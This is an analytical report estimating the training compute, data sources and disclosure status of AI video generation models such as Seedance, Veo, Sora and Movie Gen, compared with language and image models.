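ByteDance was more open about its first Seedance model. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) explains the autoencoder, the attention pattern and the order of the training stages, and mentions training on "thousands of GPUs". It does not name the chip or say how long training took. If the chips matched the H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, 2,000 of them would perform 2×10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and 9,000 would perform 2.8×10²⁵ in three months (calculated here). Training could therefore have used less compute than Movie Gen or nearly nine times as much. ByteDance's next major report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), has a long evaluation but no account of training.

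| Model | Document | Parameters | Hardware | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | Apr 2025 | Not given | TPUs, number not given | Video and images |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | Not given | TPUs, number not given | Video, images and audio |
| Seedance 1.0 | Jun 2025 | Not given | "Thousands of GPUs" | Public and licensed sources, clips of up to 12 seconds |
| Sora 2 | Sep 2025 | Not given | Not given | Public internet, partners, users and OpenAI's own staff |
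| Seedance 2.0 | Apr 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | Not given | TPUs, number not given | Video, images, audio and text |

Developers have not disclosed more about newer models. On December 1, 2026, three versions of Google's Gemini Omni led the text-to-video ranking on Arena (2026), where people vote between two anonymous outputs. Kling 4.0, xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and Seedance 2.5 followed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) repeats the Veo cards' formula but adds text to the list of data. For Veo 3.1 Lite, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card. ByteDance Seed's launch announcement for Seedance 2.5, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), focuses on features such as 30-second clips. So does Yang Chen's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Kling 4.0 launch.

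### A size limit from generation speed

According to ByteDance, Seedance 1.0 generates a 5-second 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on NVIDIA's L20, a chip with an 8-bit peak of about 239 teraFLOP/s. One L20 could therefore perform at most about 9.9×10¹⁵ operations in that time (calculated here), which limits how large the network can be.

Seedance 1.0 first makes a 480p video, then a second network, which ByteDance trained from a copy of the first, enlarges it. The autoencoder compresses 4× in time and 16×16 in space, with no patching afterwards. At 24 frames per second, the video is about 48,000 tokens at 480p and 243,000 at 1080p. If each network needed only one forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter for each token:

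2 × N × 291,000 ≤ 9.9×10¹⁵

N could then be at most 17 billion parameters. Four passes through each network at 40% utilisation would lower the limit to 1.7 billion, which seems very small for a model that topped public rankings. ByteDance may have timed several L20s working together, since it describes methods for splitting generation across chips. With eight L20s, the limit would be 136 billion, which rules out almost nothing. The calculation would be useful if ByteDance had published the number of chips.

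Even a firm limit on size would leave the training compute open, because the number of tokens processed is unknown.

### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI included Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 in a 2025 review of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It had no parameter counts or hardware figures for them, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute it put at slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. It judged that the three models produced better videos than Movie Gen, based partly on user preference tests and leaderboards. It also reasoned that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more computing hardware than Meta had used. It therefore inferred that the three models had probably taken more compute than Movie Gen, which would put them over the threshold.

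Epoch AI labels all three entries "Speculative" and gives no compute figure for any of them. Sora 2 is not in the review.

Kling and Seedance also performed very well, but Epoch AI believed their developers had too few GPUs for runs of this size. It placed them among 22 models it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

The same reasoning is better supported for language models. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on language models with known training compute, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. No similar test exists for video models, because developers report few common benchmarks and hardly any of the models have a known compute total.

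### Problems with the inference

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is too high to be a useful reference point. Movie Gen's pre-training took only about a third of that, and a model that used twice as much compute would still be at about two-thirds of the threshold.

The preference evidence for the original Sora is also mixed. Raters in Meta's imperfect comparison slightly preferred Movie Gen, which does not support the claim that Sora was better.

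The evidence for Veo is better, though Google ran the tests itself. Raters watched videos made from the 1,003 prompts in Meta's public test set and preferred Veo 2 overall. All the videos were shown at 720p, but Veo's lasted 8 seconds, most competitors' lasted 5, and those from "VideoGen", presumably Movie Gen, lasted 10. Longer clips show more action but give mistakes more time to appear, so the effect of length on the votes is hard to predict.

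Public votes do not explain why Epoch AI separated these models from Kling and Seedance. The Seedance 1.0 report reproduces Artificial Analysis' rankings from June 10, 2025. The last column, calculated for this report, gives each model's expected share of decisive votes against Sora.

| Model | Text-to-video score | Epoch AI's view of 10²⁵ FLOP | Expected share against Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.0 | 1,314 | Probably below, not ruled out | 82% |
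| Veo 3 Preview | 1,253 | Above | 76% |
| Veo 2 | 1,131 | Above | 61% |
| Kling 2.0 | 1,114 | Probably below, not ruled out | 59% |
| Sora | 1,053 | Above | – |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 1,026 | – | 46% |

Viewers preferred Seedance 1.0 to both Veo models, and Kling 2.0 to Sora. If these preferences were a reliable guide to compute, Seedance 1.0 would be the most likely to exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's classification therefore depends mainly on its beliefs about the developers' hardware.

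Part of the explanation is that Seedance 1.0 came out well after the original Sora, so its developers could use newer methods. Epoch AI partly allows for this by ruling out weaker models only if they appeared within a year of Movie Gen, but a newer model can also be better without using more compute. For example, ByteDance's Seaweed-7B used less than a tenth of the threshold compute, yet ranked second to Veo 2 and ahead of Wan 2.1 on MagicArena. On Artificial Analysis, Wan 2.1 was only 27 points behind Sora, and for animating a supplied image it was 26 points ahead. The two sites had different voters and prompts, so these results don't prove that Seaweed-7B matched Sora, but they make it doubtful that a model of Sora's quality needed ten times Seaweed-7B's compute in 2025.

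Tuning after pre-training can also change the votes with little compute. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance collected high-quality videos in several hundred categories and checked their captions by hand. It trained separate models on different subsets, each with a limited number of GPUs, and then merged them. ByteDance then trained the merged model to score well with three reward models, which predict human judgments of basic quality, motion and visual appeal. For Movie Gen, fine-tuning made more difference to raters than any plausible gap between Movie Gen and Sora.

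The number of chips a company owns is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train a video model, because Google and OpenAI also use their chips to train language models and serve customers. Neither company has published the share used for video.

### The best case for the estimate

Either company could nevertheless have easily afforded a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 7 million H100-hours and cost $14 million at $2 an hour (calculated here). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the run would have used 0.3% of that. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI trained that year, used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 40,000 could have completed the run in about a week.

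OpenAI also had a reason to spend the money, because it had seen Sora improve as training compute rose 32-fold. When it launched Sora 2, it described large-scale training on video as a major milestone towards models that understand the physical world. Google and OpenAI needed only about three times as much compute as Movie Gen to pass the threshold. Veo 3 appeared seven months after Movie Gen and generated sound with the picture, so a run of that size is quite plausible.

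This is a good argument that the companies could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the same budgets would have allowed a much smaller run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost OpenAI about $1.4 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million, or 3% of its spending on research computing.

Epoch AI is more cautious in its spending analysis than in its list. In the analysis, it estimates the training compute of Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released in December 2024, at 10²⁴ FLOP at the 10th percentile and 10²⁶ at the 90th. The 10²⁵ threshold is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, so if the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale, Sora Turbo had an even chance of exceeding it. Epoch AI's list places "Sora" above the threshold without distinguishing the two versions.

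The range summarizes the evidence better than the list. Veo 3 is the most likely of the three to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because Google had ample hardware and the model was clearly ahead of Sora and Veo 2. The evidence that the original Sora did so is much weaker.

### Applying the argument to 2026

Rankings have become even less useful as a guide to compute. In mid-2026, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, while Veo 3.1 had 1,094. Either leader would be expected to win about 66% of decisive votes against Veo 3.1. On Arena in December, Seedance 2.0 was 52 points ahead of HappyHorse-1.0. Anyone inferring compute from votes would have to explain why the two models were equal on one site and clearly different on the other.

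MiniMax H3 is a more informative comparison because its size is public, at about 20 billion active parameters. In summer 2026, H3 scored 1,184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, between Seedance 2.0 at 1,191 and Gemini Omni Flash at 1,182, with overlapping margins of error. A generator of H3's size was therefore enough to match the best closed models at animating an image, though the closed models could still be much larger or have trained on far more video. In text-to-video, H3 was 85 points behind the leader on Arena, which implies it would win about 38% of decisive votes against the leader.

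The companies also differ less clearly in funding than they used to. Yang reports that Kling raised $2.8 billion in July 2026 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Renting the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would cost about half a percent of that sum, though access to chips may still limit Kling.

### Where the video came from

OpenAI says it trained Sora 2 on information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users or its own trainers and researchers provided or generated. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said earlier that the first Sora used public and licensed material, including some from the stock-media company Shutterstock. According to Windows Central's *Was Sora AI trained using YouTube and gaming content*, Murati could not say clearly whether the training data included videos from YouTube, Instagram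 and Facebook.

Some journalists have tried to infer the training data from what the models generate. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* argues that Sora 2 can imitate the game Animal Crossing only because its training data included recordings of people playing it. That is probably right, since a model is unlikely to reproduce the look and motion of a particular game by chance. But the outputs cannot show even roughly how many such recordings OpenAI used.

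In 2024, the same outlet had obtained an internal Runway spreadsheet of YouTube channels to collect videos from, and internal NVIDIA messages about downloading videos from YouTube and elsewhere. An NVIDIA manager wrote of gathering a human lifetime of visual experience every day. At that rate, if a lifetime is 80 years, or about 700,000 hours, NVIDIA would have needed about a month to collect the 20 million hours of video it later reported for Cosmos.

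Google owns YouTube, the largest relevant video archive. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Google was training Veo 3 on YouTube videos. Google confirmed that it trains AI models on YouTube material but said it uses only a subset.

The size of that archive barely helps estimate how much video Google trained on. Factorial Funds, in its Sora estimate, cited 43 million minutes of YouTube uploads a day, which is about 260 million hours a year. The next table gives this report's calculation of how much footage a model of Movie Gen's size could process with 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16-second clips.

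| Resolution | Operations per clip | Footage processed with 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent YouTube uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 1.7×10¹⁵ | 26 million hours | 36 days |
| 768×768 | 3.3×10¹⁶ | 1.4 million hours | 2 days |

Even a run at Epoch AI's threshold could therefore use only a small part of one year's uploads. Google's advantage is having a huge and varied collection to choose from, which may well improve the videos without increasing training compute. NVIDIA, for example, kept less than a tenth of the footage it collected for Cosmos.

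### What disclosure laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow range of tasks.

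The earlier estimates put Movie Gen, Seaweed-7B and Cosmos 3 Super above 10²³ FLOP. Open-Sora 2.0 is too close to that threshold to classify, and ContentV is below it, though counting the training compute of the image models they started from could put both above. Nearly all the leading commercial video models are probably above the threshold, so it is little help in comparing their size.

The required documentation includes the parameter count and training compute, but developers give it to regulators on request and do not have to publish it. The public receives a summary of the training content, which lists the main sources and gives the amount of each type of data as a broad range. Models on the market before August 2025, including Veo 2 and Veo 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

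The EU AI Act's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could reveal more about training compute, because developers must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model passes it, and the Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. If a Veo model appeared on that list, it would be much better evidence of high training compute than a leaderboard rank, although the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities.

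California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Developers must post a summary of the datasets used to develop their generative AI systems, including the sources, whether any of the data is copyrighted or licensed, and the number of data points, which they may give as a range. The law does not require developers to disclose parameter counts or training compute, and compute cannot be calculated from the number of clips alone, even if that number is exact.

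Google DeepMind published the model cards for Veo 3.1 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash after the California law took effect, and neither adds a figure for the amount of data. A developer can meet the law's requirements in a separate document, so the cards alone do not show whether Google has complied.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would shut down Sora. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, users would lose access through the app and website on April 26, and developers would lose access on September 24.

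An OpenAI spokesperson linked the decision to shut down Sora to computing, saying that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world to advance robotics (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (CNN, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). Axios reported that Sora was using significant compute when all the leading AI companies were short of it (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

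These reasons concern the cost of running a product, and OpenAI gave no figure for it. An outside count suggests that generating Sora's public videos took little hardware. Coignion and colleagues recorded 3.3 million videos on Sora's public feed over 54 days in early 2026, or about 22 million a year. They estimate that an average AI video takes 24.4 Wh of GPU energy to generate. A year of Sora's public videos would therefore use about 540 MWh, slightly more than training Seaweed-7B once, and would require fewer than 100 H100s running continuously (calculated here).

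The real total must have been much higher if Sora was a serious drain on OpenAI's resources. The feed excluded private videos, Sora 2 may have used far more energy per video than average, and OpenAI would have needed spare GPUs for busy periods. The research team's training runs may also have used some of those resources.

OpenAI's next video models may be even harder to assess. If the team trains them for robotics research and never releases them, the public will have no videos to compare, so no one will be able to make even a speculative estimate based on viewers' preferences.

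## Growth compared with language and image models

Training compute has grown quickly in most of AI, so growth in video models needs to be compared with the overall rate. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI's page gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year in its text and 4.7 in its regression table, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The higher figure is probably the current one, because it is listed with data on 428 models up to September 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had already used 4.6 in May 2025. The interval includes both figures, so the choice makes little difference.

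According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the training compute of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend follows the five models with the most training compute at any given time, so individual releases can fall well below it. The newsletter Transformer, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

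Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the chips in the largest runs became 1.41 times as fast, the number of chips rose 1.69-fold, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplying the three rates gives only 3.6, less than the measured 4.2, because many models lack one or more of the figures. Utilisation may also have improved 1.1-fold a year, but estimates exist for only 22 models.

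Longer training runs can't increase training compute indefinitely. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that commits to a very long run may do worse than one that starts later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that language model training runs will reach that length around 2027.

### A growth rate for video

Training compute for video models grew 229-fold in 2.86 years, or 6.7 times a year, from NÜWA in November 2021 (7.2×10²¹ FLOP) to Meta's Movie Gen in October 2024 (1.65×10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI). That is faster than the trend for language models, but it rests on two data points. The table shows how the growth rate changes when either one changes. All the rates are this report's own calculations.

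| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NÜWA, Nov 2021 | Movie Gen, Oct 2024, without attention | 6.7× |
| NÜWA | Movie Gen, with attention | 8.4× |
| Phenaki, Oct 2022 | Movie Gen, with attention | 20× |
| NÜWA | Veo 3, May 2025, if it took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.0× |
| NÜWA | Cosmos 3 Super, Jun 2026 | 3.8× to 4.5× |
| Movie Gen, with attention | Cosmos 3 Super | 1.0× to 1.6× |

The second row is a better estimate than the first because it includes the compute used for attention in Movie Gen's figure, as NÜWA's estimate from GPU time already does. Starting from Google's Phenaki instead of NÜWA more than doubles the growth rate, because Phenaki used about as much compute almost a year later.

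The Veo 3 row uses Epoch AI's guess that training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the growth rate of 8.0 is a minimum if the guess is right. The rate would be 15 at 10²⁶ FLOP and 4.1 at 10²⁴.

Errors in the compute estimates could also change the result. Epoch AI's "Confident" label means an estimate should be within a factor of 3. If either the NÜWA or the Movie Gen estimate were off by that much, the annual growth factor of 8.4 between them could be as low as 5.7 or as high as 12.

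Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by fitting a line through hundreds of models. Nine video models have a disclosed or calculable compute total: NÜWA, CogVideo, Phenaki, Open-Sora 1.2, Movie Gen, Open-Sora 2.0, Seaweed-7B, ContentV and Cosmos 3 Super. Fitting a line through these, using the middle of any range, gives growth of 3.9 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 7.9 (calculated here). Video compute could have grown much more slowly than language compute or noticeably faster. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the nine models as a random sample when several were attempts to train a model cheaply.

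The gap between the largest runs is easier to interpret than the growth rates. Among disclosed models, the gap between language and video narrowed greatly over three years, then widened almost to its original size in the next year. Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, one of the largest language models of late 2021, took 8.6×10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, about 120 times as much as NÜWA. In October 2024, the highest estimate for any model was 5.0×10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, only 16 times as much as Movie Gen. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is 160 times as much as Movie Gen and 70 to 150 times as much as Cosmos 3 Super, which came out almost a year after Grok 4.

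Video models whose training compute is undisclosed may have kept up better with language models. The language model totals are also uncertain, since many of the largest are estimates for models whose developers published no figures. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI has listed both 6.4×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP.

The mix of factors behind video's growth was also different. Compute rose about 440-fold from NÜWA to Movie Gen. The average number of chips rose 77-fold, from 64 to about 4,900, the chips became 3.2 times as fast, and training took 1.4 times as long. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from an assumed rise in utilisation from 30% to 38%. On a logarithmic scale, more chips therefore account for about 70% of the growth and longer training for only 6% (calculated here).

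Movie Gen's pre-training took roughly 20 days at the assumed utilisation. Meta could have used 13 times as much compute by running the same chips for nine months. The limit on run length that language-model developers may soon reach therefore does not explain the size of video runs.

### Two Meta models, ten weeks apart

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, on July 23, 2024, and presented Movie Gen on October 4. The two are unusually easy to compare because Meta used H100s for both, in the same type of server and under the same scheduling software, and based Movie Gen's network on Llama's. The Llama figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), except for the GPU-hours, which come from an updated table in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). The attention figures, Movie Gen's GPU-hours and the ratios are this report's own calculations.

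| | Llama 3.1 405B | Movie Gen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405B | 30B | 13.5 |
| Tokens processed | 15.6 trillion | 9.2 trillion | 1.7 |
| Compute by 6NT | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.65×10²⁴ FLOP | 23 |
| Compute with attention | 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP | 12.5 |
| Most GPUs used at once | About 16,000 | 6,144 | 2.7 |
| H100-hours | 30.8 million | 2.3 million | 13 |

Llama's published total of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP matches 6NT, so it leaves out attention. It is 12 times Movie Gen's full total, which includes attention. Counting attention would raise Llama's compute, and therefore the ratio, by only about 4%, because Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens and each token attends only to earlier ones. For Movie Gen, attention adds 92%.

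Calculating from GPU-hours gives nearly the same ratio. Llama's GPU-hours imply that its chips averaged 35% of their peak throughput. This is a little below the 38 to 43% that Meta reports for the training configurations, so the hours probably include some interruptions or other work. On 16,384 GPUs, Llama's total would take 78 days, about four times as long as Movie Gen's run.

Nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the size of the network. Llama has 13.5 times as many parameters as Movie Gen but processed only 1.7 times as many tokens. For Llama's compute budget, the Llama team's scaling law gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. For a language model trained with Movie Gen's compute, the same law gives about 120 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens (calculated here). Movie Gen had a quarter as many parameters and trained on twice as many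 tokens.

This comparison treats the two kinds of token as equal, but they have little in common. A Llama token is one of 128,000 vocabulary entries and averages 3.94 characters of English, less than a word. A Movie Gen token represents a block of 16×16 pixels across 8 frames, which the autoencoder reduces to 64 numbers. Neighbouring blocks often show the same wall or sky, so many of them add almost no new information.

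The number of video tokens also depends on resolution. A 16-second Movie Gen clip is 73,728 tokens at high resolution, nine times as many as at low resolution. A caption of average length, 100 words, would be about 150 text tokens. The high-resolution clip would therefore have nearly 500 times as many tokens as its caption, but not necessarily 500 times as much information, because the amount of information per token varies.

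Llama processed 1.7 times as much material as Movie Gen measured in tokens, but over 300 times as much measured in the time a person would need to read or watch it. Reading Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 700 million hours if they were all English prose. Watching all the clips Meta trained Movie Gen on, including repeats, would take at most 2.1 million hours (calculated here). Neither is the true ratio. Reading and watching are different activities, and a quarter of Llama's tokens were mathematics and reasoning and another 17% were code.

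The two models also learn different things from a token. Llama learns to predict the next token, and the text supplies one right answer. Movie Gen's task changes with the noise level, so a second pass over the same clip gives it a somewhat different task. Training compute avoids these problems because an arithmetic operation is the same in both models, but it doesn't measure how much either model learned.

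### Image models

Training compute for image generators grew rapidly for a short period that ended early. Epoch AI estimates 4.7×10²² FLOP for OpenAI's first DALL·E (January 2021), 3.4×10²³ for DALL·E 2 (April 2022) and 5.1×10²³ for Google's Parti (June 2022). Compute for the largest run therefore rose about fivefold a year, a rate similar to that of language models.

No dedicated image generator in the table has exceeded Parti's training compute, so the disclosed maximum has not grown since mid-2022. Stable Diffusion 3, from February 2024, used 5.0×10²² FLOP, a tenth of Parti's compute and the same as the first Stable Diffusion almost two years earlier. It is the last dedicated image generator in the table, which runs to September 2025.

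There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. The estimate of 2×10²³ FLOP given earlier for FLUX, the image model behind Open-Sora 2.0, rests on guessed image counts. *Asuka-FM*, from 2026, describes a model trained on consumer hardware, so it doesn't show how much compute the largest runs used. Meta's video model Movie Gen provides a better comparison. Its first training stage, which used only still images, took about 9×10²² FLOP, nearly twice as much as all of Stable Diffusion 3's training.

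Individual entries in Epoch AI's table can be quite inaccurate. The table lists 6.0×10²⁰ FLOP for DiT-XL/2, the diffusion transformer on which Factorial Funds based its estimate for Sora, but the usual method of counting operations gives four times as much. Even if the entry for Stable Diffusion 3 were too low by the same factor, the corrected figure would still be below Parti's.

Some good image models seem to need little training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for image models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. It noted that Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards although its developer probably could not afford such a run. But image generation had also moved into larger systems, so developers may still have been spending compute on images while the record stayed flat. OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a general model trained with an estimated 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.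 Epoch AI assumed that updates of this kind took between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's original compute, a range too wide to show a trend.

Language models had already outgrown models that interpret images. Until 2020, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute, according to Epoch AI. In late 2019, for example, Google's image classifier Noisy Student took 2.6×10²² FLOP to train and its language model T5-11B took 3.3×10²². Language models then grew faster, and separate vision models never caught up. Vision became one of several abilities of the largest models.

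Video models overtook image models in training compute during this period. In 2022, Google used 66 times as much compute to train Parti, an image model, as it did to train Phenaki, a video model. Two years later, training the video model Movie Gen took six times as much compute as training Parti (calculated here).

### Why video runs have stayed smaller

Video models take a lot of compute to run, which gives developers a reason to keep them small. A 16-second clip from Movie Gen would take about 5.4×10¹⁷ operations before upscaling, assuming 50 passes through the network. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, could generate about 670,000 tokens with the same compute, enough for several novels. Generating 6 million clips would use as much compute as all of Movie Gen's pre-training. Llama would have to generate 47 trillion tokens, three times its training set, to match its own pre-training compute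 (all calculated here).

Six million clips is not many for a popular service. Sora's public feed alone was growing by about 22 million videos a year in early 2026. Developers of video products therefore have to worry about generation costs sooner than language model developers do. OpenAI cited compute costs when it closed Sora.

This explains the small networks better than the small training runs, because a developer can train a small network for longer. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models, training them for much longer than its scaling law recommended. Movie Gen would have cost the same to run if it had been trained for 12 times as long.

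Revenue is a plausible reason for not paying for that. The most direct evidence concerns MiniMax, which sells both language and video models and had to publish its computing costs when it listed its shares. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the company spent $5 million to $51 million on the final training of its Hailuo 02 video model, with a median of $18 million. That was about 40% of the compute for all its final training runs in 2025. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue that year.

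MiniMax did not disclose Hailuo 02's training compute, and Denain and Wu defend their estimate partly by pointing to the revenue, arguing that companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. It would therefore be circular to treat the match as evidence that spending follows revenue. The estimate is still useful as a guess at the scale of a commercial video model. At the middle of their assumptions about prices and utilisation, $18 million buys about 7×10²⁴ FLOP, twice Movie Gen's total, and the full range is 2×10²⁴ to 2×10²⁵ (calculated here). MiniMax, which earned a third of its revenue from video, may well have trained a larger video model than Meta, which had no video product to sell.

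Competition for chips inside a company is hard to separate from revenue. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 occupied its cluster for 90 to 165 days, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 86 million to 396 million H100-hours, or 37 to 170 times the estimate for Movie Gen. Each year, according to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language runs grows fivefold, while the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold. Longer runs cover part of the difference, and the rest has to come from chips bought earlier or taken from other uses. Serving customers adds to the competition for chips. In a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

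A company that is short of compute still chooses which projects to cut. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. OpenAI closed Sora that year. Its budget could have covered any plausible video training run, so the decision must have depended on what else the chips could be used for. Expected revenue and the hope that language models will speed up research were probably both factors.

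A shortage of usable data is a weaker explanation, at least for the largest companies. A model of Movie Gen's size would have to train on 5.2 million hours of high-resolution footage, counting repeats, to use as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B (calculated here). Stability AI and Meta each kept no more than about 440,000 hours after filtering, so either would have had to go through its footage at least 12 times. That may do little harm, since Valeo's driving models still performed well with far more repetition. NVIDIA started with 20 million hours, and people upload more than ten times that to YouTube every year.

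Variety in subjects and styles may be harder for video developers to find than footage. *Movie Gen* states that image-text pairs are easier to collect across many subjects and styles than captioned video, which is one reason Meta trained on both. Language developers could still expand quickly at this stage. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and raised the compute of its largest model almost 50-fold in a year. No video developer has reported a comparable increase in filtered data.

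The last possible explanation is that larger video models improve too little to justify their cost. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super barely outscored the much smaller Nano, though Nano was trained for longer. But returns shrink for language models too, and Meta still trained a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that model scores 87.3, compared with 83.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 69.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

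Language developers have a way to predict the benefit of more compute that video developers lack. The Llama team trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP, related their error to scores on a test of science questions, and forecast the score of a model with 3,800 times as much compute. The forecast was only slightly too low. The published scaling laws for video predict only training error, and Epoch AI found no standard benchmark for the leading video models. Without a comparable forecast, managers may be less willing to approve large video runs, even if the returns are as good as for language.

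Revenue and competition for chips together explain the most, since they account for the difference between two models from one company with the same hardware. Serving cost explains why the extra compute did not go into larger video networks. Whether additional compute brings weak returns for video is still unknown, because nobody has published a video run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Video inside general models

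Video generation may become part of general models, as image generation has. Google's Gemini Omni models, which led Arena's December ranking, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 are steps in that direction. The shift is far from complete, as Kling 4.0, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and Seedance 2.5 are still sold as video models. Google has not published how much of Gemini Omni's network is used for video.

If more developers take this route, growth figures for video will become easy to misread. If a company added video generation to a model that took as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, the system's total training compute would be 12 times Movie Gen's before any training on video. Counting only the video training would avoid this problem, but it would leave out what the model had already learned about objects and events from text, which may well improve its videos. Developers would have to report the two amounts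 separately, which they have not done for images.
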